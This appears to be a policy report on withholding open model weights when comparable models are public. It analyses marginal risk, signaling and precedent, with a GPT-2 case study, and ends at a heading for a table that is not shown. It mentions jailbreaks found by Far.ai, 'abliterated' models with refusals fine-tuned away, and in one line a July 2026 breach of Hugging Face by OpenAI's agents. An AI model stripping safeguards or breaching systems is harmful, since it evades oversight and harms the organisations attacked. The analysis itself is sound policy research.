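# Withholding AI model weights when comparable models are already public: precedent and signaling value

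## What is being withheld, and when does a public model count as equivalent?

In AI policy, withholding is a developer's decision not to publish the weights of a model it has trained. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer. The safety case for withholding is that it keeps dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, away from people who would misuse them. That case is much less clear once a comparable model is public, meaning one that gives roughly the same dangerous capabilities to anyone who downloads it. Whether withholding still does any good then is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what publication changes and on what "comparable" means.

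### Weights, hosted access and publication

A developer that keeps its weights can still offer the public hosted access, where users type into a web page or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), and the developer's servers do the computing. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence or training data. Some developers choose staged release, widening access in steps with time between them to observe the effects.

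Hosted access lets a developer watch for misuse, ban users, add filters and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Removing a download page leaves existing copies in use, and copies can spread by other routes. For example, a 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that the company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Very large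 models are a partial exception because they usually run in commercial data centres, where a legal takedown request is more likely to work.

Releasing weights also weakens safeguards. Anyone running a model on their own machine can switch off the filters around it. Refusals trained into the weights survive the download, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Safeguards on hosted models can be defeated too, though the companies running those models can patch the flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

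### Marginal risk and capability thresholds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds relative to a stated baseline. Suppose a hundred people want an AI model to help them write ransomware, and twenty succeed with model A, whose weights are public. A developer then publishes model B. B's marginal risk relative to A is zero if twenty people still succeed, and three if twenty-three do. If the baseline is instead a world with search engines but no AI, in which five would have succeeded, the marginal risk is fifteen even if B is no more capable than A. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether B counts as adding risk before anyone has tested it.

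The concept of marginal risk became more prominent in the debate over open weights in 2024. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues presented a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and most of those who submitted comments to NTIA that year agreed with the approach. NTIA set three conditions for a marginal risk. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, exceed the risk from other technologies and lesser AI models, and come from future models, beyond the risk from those whose weights are already public. The last condition is hard to meet for a model with a close public match. NTIA nevertheless warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

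Developers have mostly based their own rules on capability thresholds rather than marginal risk. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or not release a model, and a safety framework is the published policy that contains such thresholds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework by October 2025. OpenAI's, for instance, sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". Because these thresholds describe what a model can do rather than what its release would change, a model can cross one and still have a marginal risk near zero. Some frameworks contain competitor clauses, which let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival has released a similar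 model with weaker ones.

### What "equivalent" can mean

Equal benchmark scores are the easiest definition of equivalence to check, but the least reliable. In October 2026 the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), on finding flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. A score obtained this way is weak evidence of how a model would perform on code it has not seen before.

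For misuse, a more relevant standard is equal performance on dangerous tasks after hostile fine-tuning, because a serious attacker will modify the model. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which developers filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, which markedly reduced what the models knew about it and made that knowledge harder to restore. Results vary, and one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. When filtering works well, though, a public model could match a new model on every general benchmark and still be far less useful to someone planning a biological attack.

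Then there is practical usability: what the model costs to run, what hardware it needs, and whether it can keep going through a long job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated Chinese open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. ("Agentic" tasks are those in which a model plans and acts over many steps.)

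GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, shows that a model can count as equivalent by one of these standards and not by another. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as able to match the agentic capabilities of models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the older Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. AISI also ran it ten times through a simulated attack on a corporate network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about where Opus 4.5 had.

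So the public model that matched Opus 4.6 on short tests matched only Opus 4.6's predecessor on a whole intrusion. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task. The tests also do not show what the open models could do after hostile fine-tuning. AISI made no special effort to optimise these models and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. But GLM-5.2 was cheaper. At the developers' advertised rates, a long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with either Opus model.

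A model that falls short of equivalence can still be dangerous. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, got GLM-5.3 to produce working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The result appears in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

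### How far open models trail

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the gap at about three months.

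The newest estimate of the lag is even shorter for one model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had been released. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. All such figures exclude models that laboratories have built but not released.

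The lag looks longer for hacking. In July, AISI put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the closed frontier. The two studies use different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened over the summer, and Barry's figure predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. Strength in other areas does not guarantee strength in hacking. Moonshot says Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder.

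Public benchmarks may also overstate the performance of open models in general. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. It suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from outside hosting companies that run open models badly.

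Even if the lag were twice as long, the question of withholding would come back with each generation. For 64 days no downloadable model equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and keeping its weights private kept that level of general ability on hosted services. After Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the same policy needed another justification, at least for capabilities that the index reflects. By December Anthropic had a stronger model, Fable 5.2, and the cycle had begun again. For developers somewhat behind the frontier, a comparable model is already public when they finish training. Amazon published Ergo four weeks after the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a higher-scoring model, had become public. A general index can't establish whether Ergo's dangerous capabilities also had a public match.

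### The premise that withholding protects no one directly

The argument against withholding starts from the premise that keeping a model back adds no direct protection when a comparable one is already public, because anyone who cannot get the withheld model will use the public one. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which misuse risk would stay the same if a company weakened its safeguards to a competitor's level. Publishing weights is a more drastic step, but the same conditions apply.

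For a public model to count as equivalent, misusers must know about it. The GovAI researchers call this questionable, since information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public and people may choose a famous model over a more capable but obscure one. Leading open-weight models in 2026 seem fairly likely to meet this condition. GLM-5.2 made headlines, and CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under "abliterated", the term for models modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Still, the publicity from a well-known company's release could reach people who had never looked for such a model.

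They must also be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues rate this as questionable too, largely because moving from a hosted model to an open one takes hardware and some skill. Switching between two open models is easier, but some difficulty remains if the new model is much smaller than the existing one. More people can run a model on a home computer than can run an equally capable one that needs a rack of specialised chips.

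The weakest condition is that misusers gain nothing from using both models together. The GovAI researchers consider this unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination than either could alone. Equal average scores are little evidence that it holds, since two models can have the same average and fail on different tasks. The researchers' brief leaves open how large the effect would be for a given pair.

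Harms other than misuse fit the premise less well. The harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people exposed to a model, regardless of what other models are available. The risk of losing control may also add up across models. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 1 − 0.99², or just under 2%.

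The premise that comparable models are already public is therefore an approximation, and it is most accurate for misuse by determined attackers. It is still worth assuming, because it makes withholding hardest to justify. If withholding the weights stops no attack, any value it has must come from its effect on what developers and governments do later.

Supporters of restraint say that if a developer publishes weights whenever a rival has already released a comparable model, nobody will believe its thresholds when it trains a model with no public equivalent, and governments will by then have less room to regulate. Critics respond that withholding such weights stops no attacker and takes a useful tool from everyone else, including defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

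## How could withholding help if it blocks no one?

Suppose a developer finishes a model whose hacking skills GLM-5.3 already matches, and decides to keep the weights private. The decision stops no attack, but it could still do some good by influencing other people. It could set a precedent that changes what developers and governments decide about a more dangerous model later. It could be a signal that changes what people believe about the developer, such as whether it would keep a promise to withhold a model with no public equivalent. Or it could create a coordination point, a shared limit for developers who are willing to stop together.

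Precedent, signaling and coordination can occur separately. A company that keeps its weights private only to protect its sales reveals little about its concern for safety, but it may still set a precedent if the industry gets used to the practice and follows it later. A sincere signal may also fail to set a precedent, because rivals can believe it and publish their own weights anyway. A coordination point can work without a good reason for it, as long as everyone can see where it is.

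### Precedent and the decision rule

Withholding a harmless model can set a useful precedent, but only if there will be a later release that should be prevented. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini calls OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 completely unfounded, but thinks the people who worried about later models were right.

Whether the precedent justifies its cost is a matter of expected value. A developer should withhold if

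Δp × H > C

where Δp is the rise in the chance that something prevents a later dangerous release, H is the harm that release would do, and C is the cost of withholding now. C includes what the public loses as well as what the developer loses, and H and C must be in the same units. If H is 200 times C, withholding pays as soon as Δp exceeds 1/200, or half a percentage point. Defenders of restraint can therefore admit that one decision has a tiny effect and still recommend it. The drawback is that a large enough H would justify almost any sacrifice, so a serious argument for withholding has to give some reason to think that Δp is not practically zero.

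Suppose five developers will each be able to build a very dangerous model in a few years. One release is enough to do the harm, so all five must hold back to prevent it. Let C = 1 and H = 200, and suppose that if one developer withholds a harmless model today, its probability of holding back later rises by 0.1.

| Chance that each developer holds back | Chance that all five do | The same, after one developer's chance rises by 0.1 | Δp | Δp × H |
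|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.369 | 0.041 | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0024 | 0.0032 | 0.0008 | 0.16 |

In the first world, the expected benefit of withholding is about eight times what the developer gives up. In the second, it is about a sixth. The results differ because withholding matters only if the other four also hold back. The probability of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%, in the first world and 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, in the second, which makes withholding symbolic there. With these values of C and H, withholding breaks even when each of the other four has about a 47% chance of holding back.

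The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the five developers decide independently, so it leaves out imitation, which is much of what people mean by a precedent. If one developer's restraint also raised the probability for each of the other four from 0.8 to 0.82, the benefit would nearly double, to 15.8. In the pessimistic world, raising it from 0.3 to 0.32 would bring the benefit to only 0.35, still well below the cost.

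The benefit also depends on how many developers must hold back. If there were ten, each with a 0.8 probability of doing so, the benefit would fall from 8.2 to 2.7. With fifteen, it would be 0.9, just under the loss from withholding. So as more companies become able to train dangerous models, voluntary restraint by any one of them is worth less, even if none of them becomes more reckless. A law that bound every developer would change this, because restraint would no longer depend on separate decisions. To make up for the loss, withholding would then need to raise the chance of an effective law by only half a percentage point.

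Δp can also be negative. If a company repeatedly withholds harmless models, warning of danger each time, people may take its warnings less seriously when a dangerous model arrives. In that case the rule favours publishing even if withholding has no other drawback.

### Somewhere to stop

A line that every developer recognises may help keep the chance of holding back closer to 0.8 than to 0.3. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such lines in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Grand Central's only special advantage was that each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called this kind of choice a focal point. He also applied the idea to limits in war. Two enemies can both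 recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit without negotiating, but a limit on the size of the weapons has no obvious value for them to settle on.

"No open weights above this capability threshold" is a fairly simple rule for developers to follow. Adding "unless a similar model is already public" makes it much harder to use, because developers would have to agree on what counts as similar. For instance, two developers could look at AISI's mixed results for GLM-5.2 and disagree about whether the exception applied. A developer that withholds weights even when it could claim the exception helps keep the rule simple. This argument applies most directly to models with a public match, since those are the ones the exception would cover.

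One objection is that once somebody has published a model above a capability threshold, that capability is public, and withholding other models can't undo that. I think this objection is right about the capability in question. Withholding could then help only by discouraging developers from publishing models that cross the next threshold, such as the one between "High" and "Critical" in OpenAI's framework, and only if other developers saw the two thresholds as connected.

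### When a shared line helps

A shared line on publishing weights helps only if each developer would rather stop there as long as the others do too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but will each settle for a hare alone if they doubt the others will turn up. If each developer would rather publish regardless of what the others do, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and a line that everyone can see changes nothing. Developers that earn money from hosted access may well have different preferences from developers that depend on wide adoption of their weights.

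Even in a stag hunt, a developer needs some confidence that the others will cooperate before it gives anything up. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the possibility that well-intentioned companies could use their technological lead to establish norms. For that to work, others must be able to tell that the companies' intentions are good.

### When withholding reveals commitment

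A developer knows better than anyone else whether it would hold back a truly dangerous model, but it has a reason to promise restraint even if it doesn't mean it. Economists have a standard account of how someone in that position can be believable. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses the example of education. Employers cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how long the applicant studied.

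*Signaling, Screening, and Information* describes a version with two groups of workers, in which a year of education costs one group c₁ and the other a smaller amount, c₂. Suppose that employers pay a premium R to anyone with e years of education. Only the second group will find it worthwhile to study that long if

c₂e < R < c₁e

Employers can then identify the second group by their education, even if it teaches them nothing. If c₁e is also below R, both groups study and employers can't use a degree to tell them apart.

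The same condition applies to withholding. A reputation for restraint can bring a developer benefits such as trust from governments. Withholding identifies committed developers if they lose less by it than this reputation is worth, while uncommitted developers lose more. There is some reason to expect this difference, since a committed developer also values the chance to prevent later harm. But a company that sells hosted access may profit from keeping its weights private, whatever it thinks about safety. In that case neither type loses anything by withholding, so both will do it.

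Labour markets offer some evidence that a signal becomes less informative when anyone can send it. MIT IDE's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring* describes an online platform where workers could mark themselves, free of charge, as available for more than 30 hours a week. The marker was useful at first, but eventually 88.6% of workers had chosen it, however busy they were, and those workers accepted invitations barely more often than the rest. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulated a market in which language models had made written applications useless as a signal of ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

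Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect for a developer. Start from a 50% belief that the developer is committed to safety, and assume that committed developers withhold 90% of the time. If uncommitted ones withhold 80% of the time for commercial reasons, the belief after the developer withholds is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

If uncommitted developers withhold only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%. So observers need to know how often a company with no interest in safety would also have withheld its weights.

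In the commercial case, committed developers publish 10% of the time and uncommitted ones 20%, so when a developer publishes, observers' estimate of the chance that it is committed falls from 50% to 33%. Withholding raises that estimate only to 53%. A company in an industry that mostly keeps its weights private may therefore have more reputation to lose by publishing than to gain by withholding.

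The 90% figure is generous when a comparable model is already public. A developer could care a great deal about safety, conclude that publishing adds almost no risk, and want defenders to have the model. If only half of committed developers withheld in such cases, while 80% of uncommitted ones did so for commercial reasons, withholding would lower the belief to 38%, and observers would be right to treat withholding as a sign of commercial interest.

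*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* lists considerations that help separate these cases. One is fakeability, meaning how easily a company can send the signal without doing what it stands for. Anyone can check whether a company has published its weights, but its motive for withholding them is much easier to fake. Another is context, since withholding is more surprising, and so more informative, from a company that has published all its earlier models than from one that has never published any.

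### Different ways to pay for a signal

An action can work as a signal even if it has no direct effect. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) gives the example of American nuclear weapons kept in allied countries. They are unlikely to change the outcome of a nuclear war, because the United States can strike from far away, but the expense and risk of keeping them there can help show that it would defend its allies.

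Political scientists used the theory to explain how states make threats and promises believable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sinking costs, as by paying to mobilise troops, from tying hands, or making a public commitment that the leader would suffer at home for breaking. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Quek added two more types by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The right-hand column below applies his four types to a developer.

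| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Possible form for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Giving up the users that an open release would have attracted at launch |
| Installment | Over time, whatever happens later | Paying to run and monitor hosted access while rivals give their weights away |
| Tied hands | Later, and only for breaking the commitment | Promising publicly not to release, and losing trust if it does |
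| Reducible | Now, but the sender can recover the cost by keeping the commitment | Building a vetted-access service that earns its money back only while the weights stay private |

Withholding mostly involves installment costs, which a developer incurs over time and can stop incurring. Quek identifies this as a weakness in some signals of this type. A developer that withholds its weights in January can publish them in June. Quek suggests that such a signal may need support from something that ties the sender's hands. For a developer, that could be a public commitment specific enough for outsiders to notice if the company breaks it.

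The size of the cost also matters. In Quek's experiments, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones for three of the four types, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. For the fourth type, reducible costs, even small costs helped. The experiments concerned signals between states, so they are only indirect evidence about companies, but they suggest that a developer gains little credibility by withholding a model that few people would have downloaded.

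Fearon's result that nobody bluffs also depends on treating the two mechanisms separately. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money and also makes victory more likely. Once his model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. Keeping weights private similarly reduces adoption somewhat and strengthens the developer's position as the only seller of the model.

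*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four mechanisms to AI and includes a case study on how companies develop and release language models. One example is Anthropic's decision to delay Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, which the study treats as an installment cost. That delay applied to hosted access rather than weights, and it ended once a comparable product was available, whereas this report considers withholding after that point. CSET also warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so a developer that wants its restraint to be seen as a safety decision would do well to explain it.

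A signal about today's model may not reveal much about a developer's conduct years from now. Patell and Guest (2026) examine a similar problem for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. The "power shift" problem is that good behaviour under today's constraints may be weak evidence of how an actor will behave once it has far more power. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things.

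Both difficulties apply to developers too. A company gives up relatively little by withholding a model that has a public match, so it could build a reputation this way and then abandon it when a release would be worth far more. Its leadership may also have changed by then. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where observers start out uncertain, since a modest increase in confidence may then change what they do. Likewise, in a stag hunt, a signal has to make other developers confident enough to hold back themselves, but it need not prove that the developer sending it will hold back.

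### The moral argument

Some people object to publishing regardless of its influence on others, because they think "someone else already did it" is no excuse for contributing to harm. If they are right, a developer should withhold even when Δp is zero. A developer can satisfy this moral argument by withholding quietly, but withholding sets a precedent or sends a signal only if other people notice.

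The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this kind of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He observed that most people are reluctant to take it very seriously, but that people who judge actions mainly or wholly by their consequences will find it very hard to rebut. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred baked beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover's principle of divisibility holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

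David Krueger, an AI professor who initiated the Statement on AI Risk, makes a related objection to marginal risk arguments on his Substack, *The Real AI*. He imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and says that finding out another laboratory is just as careless would not make this acceptable. He adds that a developer can make any marginal risk look small by taking smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

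The bandit and laboratory examples show why it is wrong to ignore small additions to harm. They don't settle the case of a model that adds no harm, because each bandit takes some beans and each laboratory makes a pandemic more likely.

Williams and colleagues give a closer example. A worker spends his career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill even if that mine alone had taken precautions. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable. They set aside the usual "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, because otherwise all five could escape responsibility by blaming the others.

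The best reply is that the example concerns who is responsible for a harm, whereas a developer has to decide whether a precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The worker gains nothing from being unprotected, so there is no reason to leave him exposed, but withholding weights deprives defenders and other users of something useful. The timing also differs, because the mines could have prevented the illness if enough of them had acted, while a developer second in line to publish cannot undo the first release by withholding its own model.

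This reply is strong if the second release adds no harm, but it doesn't answer every moral objection. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of lecture notes on Glover, describes the objection that taking advantage of other people's restraint is unfair, and therefore wrong, even if it doesn't burden them. A developer that publishes while most of its rivals hold back may be doing this, though the objection is weaker once most of them have published.

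Glover also considered what would happen if people generally accepted the excuse. As Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) summarises the problem, people would use bad arguments about making no difference to rationalise terrible behaviour. One possible solution is to keep the principle "esoteric", known only to the few people who can apply it correctly. A developer that publishes weights cannot do this, because everyone can see the release and other companies can use the same justification. Someone who cares only about consequences therefore has to count the excuse's effect on later releases, which is part of Δp.

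## What did the withholding of GPT-2 achieve?

In 2019 OpenAI kept the weights of its language model GPT-2 private for almost nine months, partly to set a precedent. For the last eleven weeks, a close copy was available to anyone, so withholding the weights could no longer protect many people directly. The episode is therefore an early test of whether withholding has any value once a comparable model is public.

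### The decision of February 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was much better than earlier models at continuing a prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent prose. When it was given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it invented a biologist from the University of La Paz who had been exploring the mountains.

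On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, along with the weights of a version less than a tenth of the full model's size. It withheld the larger versions and the training data. In a blog post, OpenAI warned that people could use such models to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment. OpenAI wasn't sure that withholding this model was right, but it believed that AI researchers would eventually have to work out norms for publishing risky work.

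*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, found that setting an example was part of OpenAI's plan from the start. A senior OpenAI employee, whom the thesis calls Cameron, told Shevlane that the company withheld GPT-2 partly because of possible misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". Cameron said that progress was fast, and that if researchers didn't start changing their norms while it still looked like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. Cameron was speaking in 2020 and had some reason to make the decision sound far-sighted, but the February post already contained a milder version of the same argument.

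OpenAI did not set out to withhold a model that had a public equivalent. In January, Cameron and his colleagues read a Google blog post that named "generating realistic, long articles" as a possible use of a related model. They expected Google to publish in the normal way and wanted to frame the discussion before it did.

Many researchers disliked the decision. Some saw it as a publicity stunt, and others complained that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. One joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8 points. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two.

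Shevlane attributes some of this hostility to competition for credit among researchers. A laboratory that warns of a dangerous new capability is also claiming to have built something new and powerful, so other researchers had a reason to hear OpenAI's warning as a boast, whether or not it was sincere.

In May OpenAI began to describe its approach as staged release. By August, according to its follow-up post *GPT-2* (2019), the company had published versions with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters. It had also given a few outside research groups access to larger versions to study subjects such as terrorist misuse and the detection of machine-written text.

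### Connor Leahy's copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had trained a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone could convince him he was wrong. The project had taken him about 200 hours, and Google had given him computing time that he valued at around $43,000. OpenAI's secrecy had made the work more attractive, as he told Shevlane it was "much cooler to do something scary".

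Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of the people who had built GPT-2. Clark told him more about possible misuse than was in the blog post, using Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. After the call, Leahy was more worried about misuse but still inclined to publish.

He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that the direct effects of publishing would probably not be very bad, but he was concerned about much more powerful systems in the future. He argued that laboratories would need to be able to take their time to make those systems safe, and that the staged release of GPT-2 was a step towards a norm that allowed this.

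Leahy agreed immediately. In the post announcing his new decision, he argued that researchers need accepted safety norms before somebody creates something truly dangerous, and should be able to delay a release without ridicule. He told Shevlane that he hadn't wanted to become the "famous case" of the first person to break such a norm.

An argument about precedent changed Leahy's mind after a detailed account of the possible misuse had not been enough. This is good evidence that someone who doubts the misuse argument for withholding can still accept the precedent argument. It is weaker evidence about researchers in general, because Leahy already admired MIRI and had publicly asked people to argue with him.

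Leahy's copy was also poor, according to the scores he published in a short *Addendum* to his announcement. They measure perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower scores are better. A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

| Test | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
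| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his model was less dangerous than even the small one OpenAI had published in February. He still withheld it because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and because publishing it would undermine his message.

Critics objected that Leahy's restraint was purely symbolic, because the model he withheld was worse than one anyone could download for free, and that it won him attention and a place in the GPT-2 story. One critic suspected that Leahy was influenced more by respectful treatment from people he admired than by their arguments. Leahy agreed that the gesture was symbolic.

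The student's decision had little value as a costly signal, because he knew when he announced it that he was giving up almost nothing. It was more useful as a precedent, since others could still follow his example of asking for advice and then holding back. But it could not show what someone with a good copy of GPT-2 would do.

### OpenGPT-2

On 22 August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published the weights of a good copy of GPT-2 that they had trained themselves, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter version two days earlier and was still withholding the largest one.

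*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reported that the copy's perplexities were similar to the original's on most datasets. According to Shevlane, the copy generally scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. Perplexity doesn't measure how useful a model is for propaganda or spam, but the copy and the full GPT-2 were so similar in size, design and training text that a large practical difference seems unlikely.

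The students had no previous experience with language models. They reused much of the code of Grover, a model that another research team had built to generate and detect fake news, and estimated that training a copy from scratch would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They trained ten versions, of which the first was the best, so the whole project used around $500,000 worth of computing, which Google provided for free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could have trained a model for under $10,000.

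In Gokaslan's view, Google had a commercial reason to be generous, because it was competing with the chipmaker NVIDIA and wanted researchers to train large language models on Google's chips. Google asked the students to release their model quietly.

Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing. The first was that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and since two beginners had copied it, many other people could too. The second was that large language models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. The students had wanted to study GPT-2 itself but were not given access. They had emailed technical questions to some of its creators and received no reply.

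The Brown students did not tell OpenAI's policy team what they planned, so OpenAI had no conversation with them like the one it had with Leahy, who had announced his intentions weeks in advance. No one can know whether a call from Clark or Shlegeris would have changed the students' minds, but a norm that depends on persuasion can only work if people reveal their plans before they publish.

After OpenGPT-2 came out, OpenAI kept to its existing plan rather than releasing its own model at once or deciding never to release it. In its follow-up post of 20 August, OpenAI had said that it planned to publish the full model in a few months, unless its research partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it a reason not to. It published the model on 5 November, 75 days after the students released theirs.

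In *GPT-2* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the weights, OpenAI said it knew that larger language models had come out since August. It had kept to its release plan "to provide the community with a test case of a full staged release process", which it hoped would help future developers of powerful models. It said it was publishing the weights to help people detect GPT-2's output. It added that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that motivated actors could build such models themselves. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release.

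OpenAI's restraint must have given little protection during those 75 days, especially after September, when the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model whose output was easier to steer. The remaining value of the restraint was as an example to other researchers. Clark had told MIT Technology Review in August that AI researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own.

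The example was modest. OpenAI had set its schedule before the copy appeared, and keeping to it meant a delay of eleven weeks. This showed that a developer can follow an announced plan after somebody else has published, which is useful for anyone who doubts such promises. But the plan ended in publication, so GPT-2 is not a precedent for keeping weights private indefinitely after a rival releases a similar model, which requires a developer to give up much more.

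### Who else held back

OpenAI's strategy depended on the actions of every other group that could train a similar model. Shevlane traced what several of them did. The last column gives the reasons they stated or his interviewees reported.
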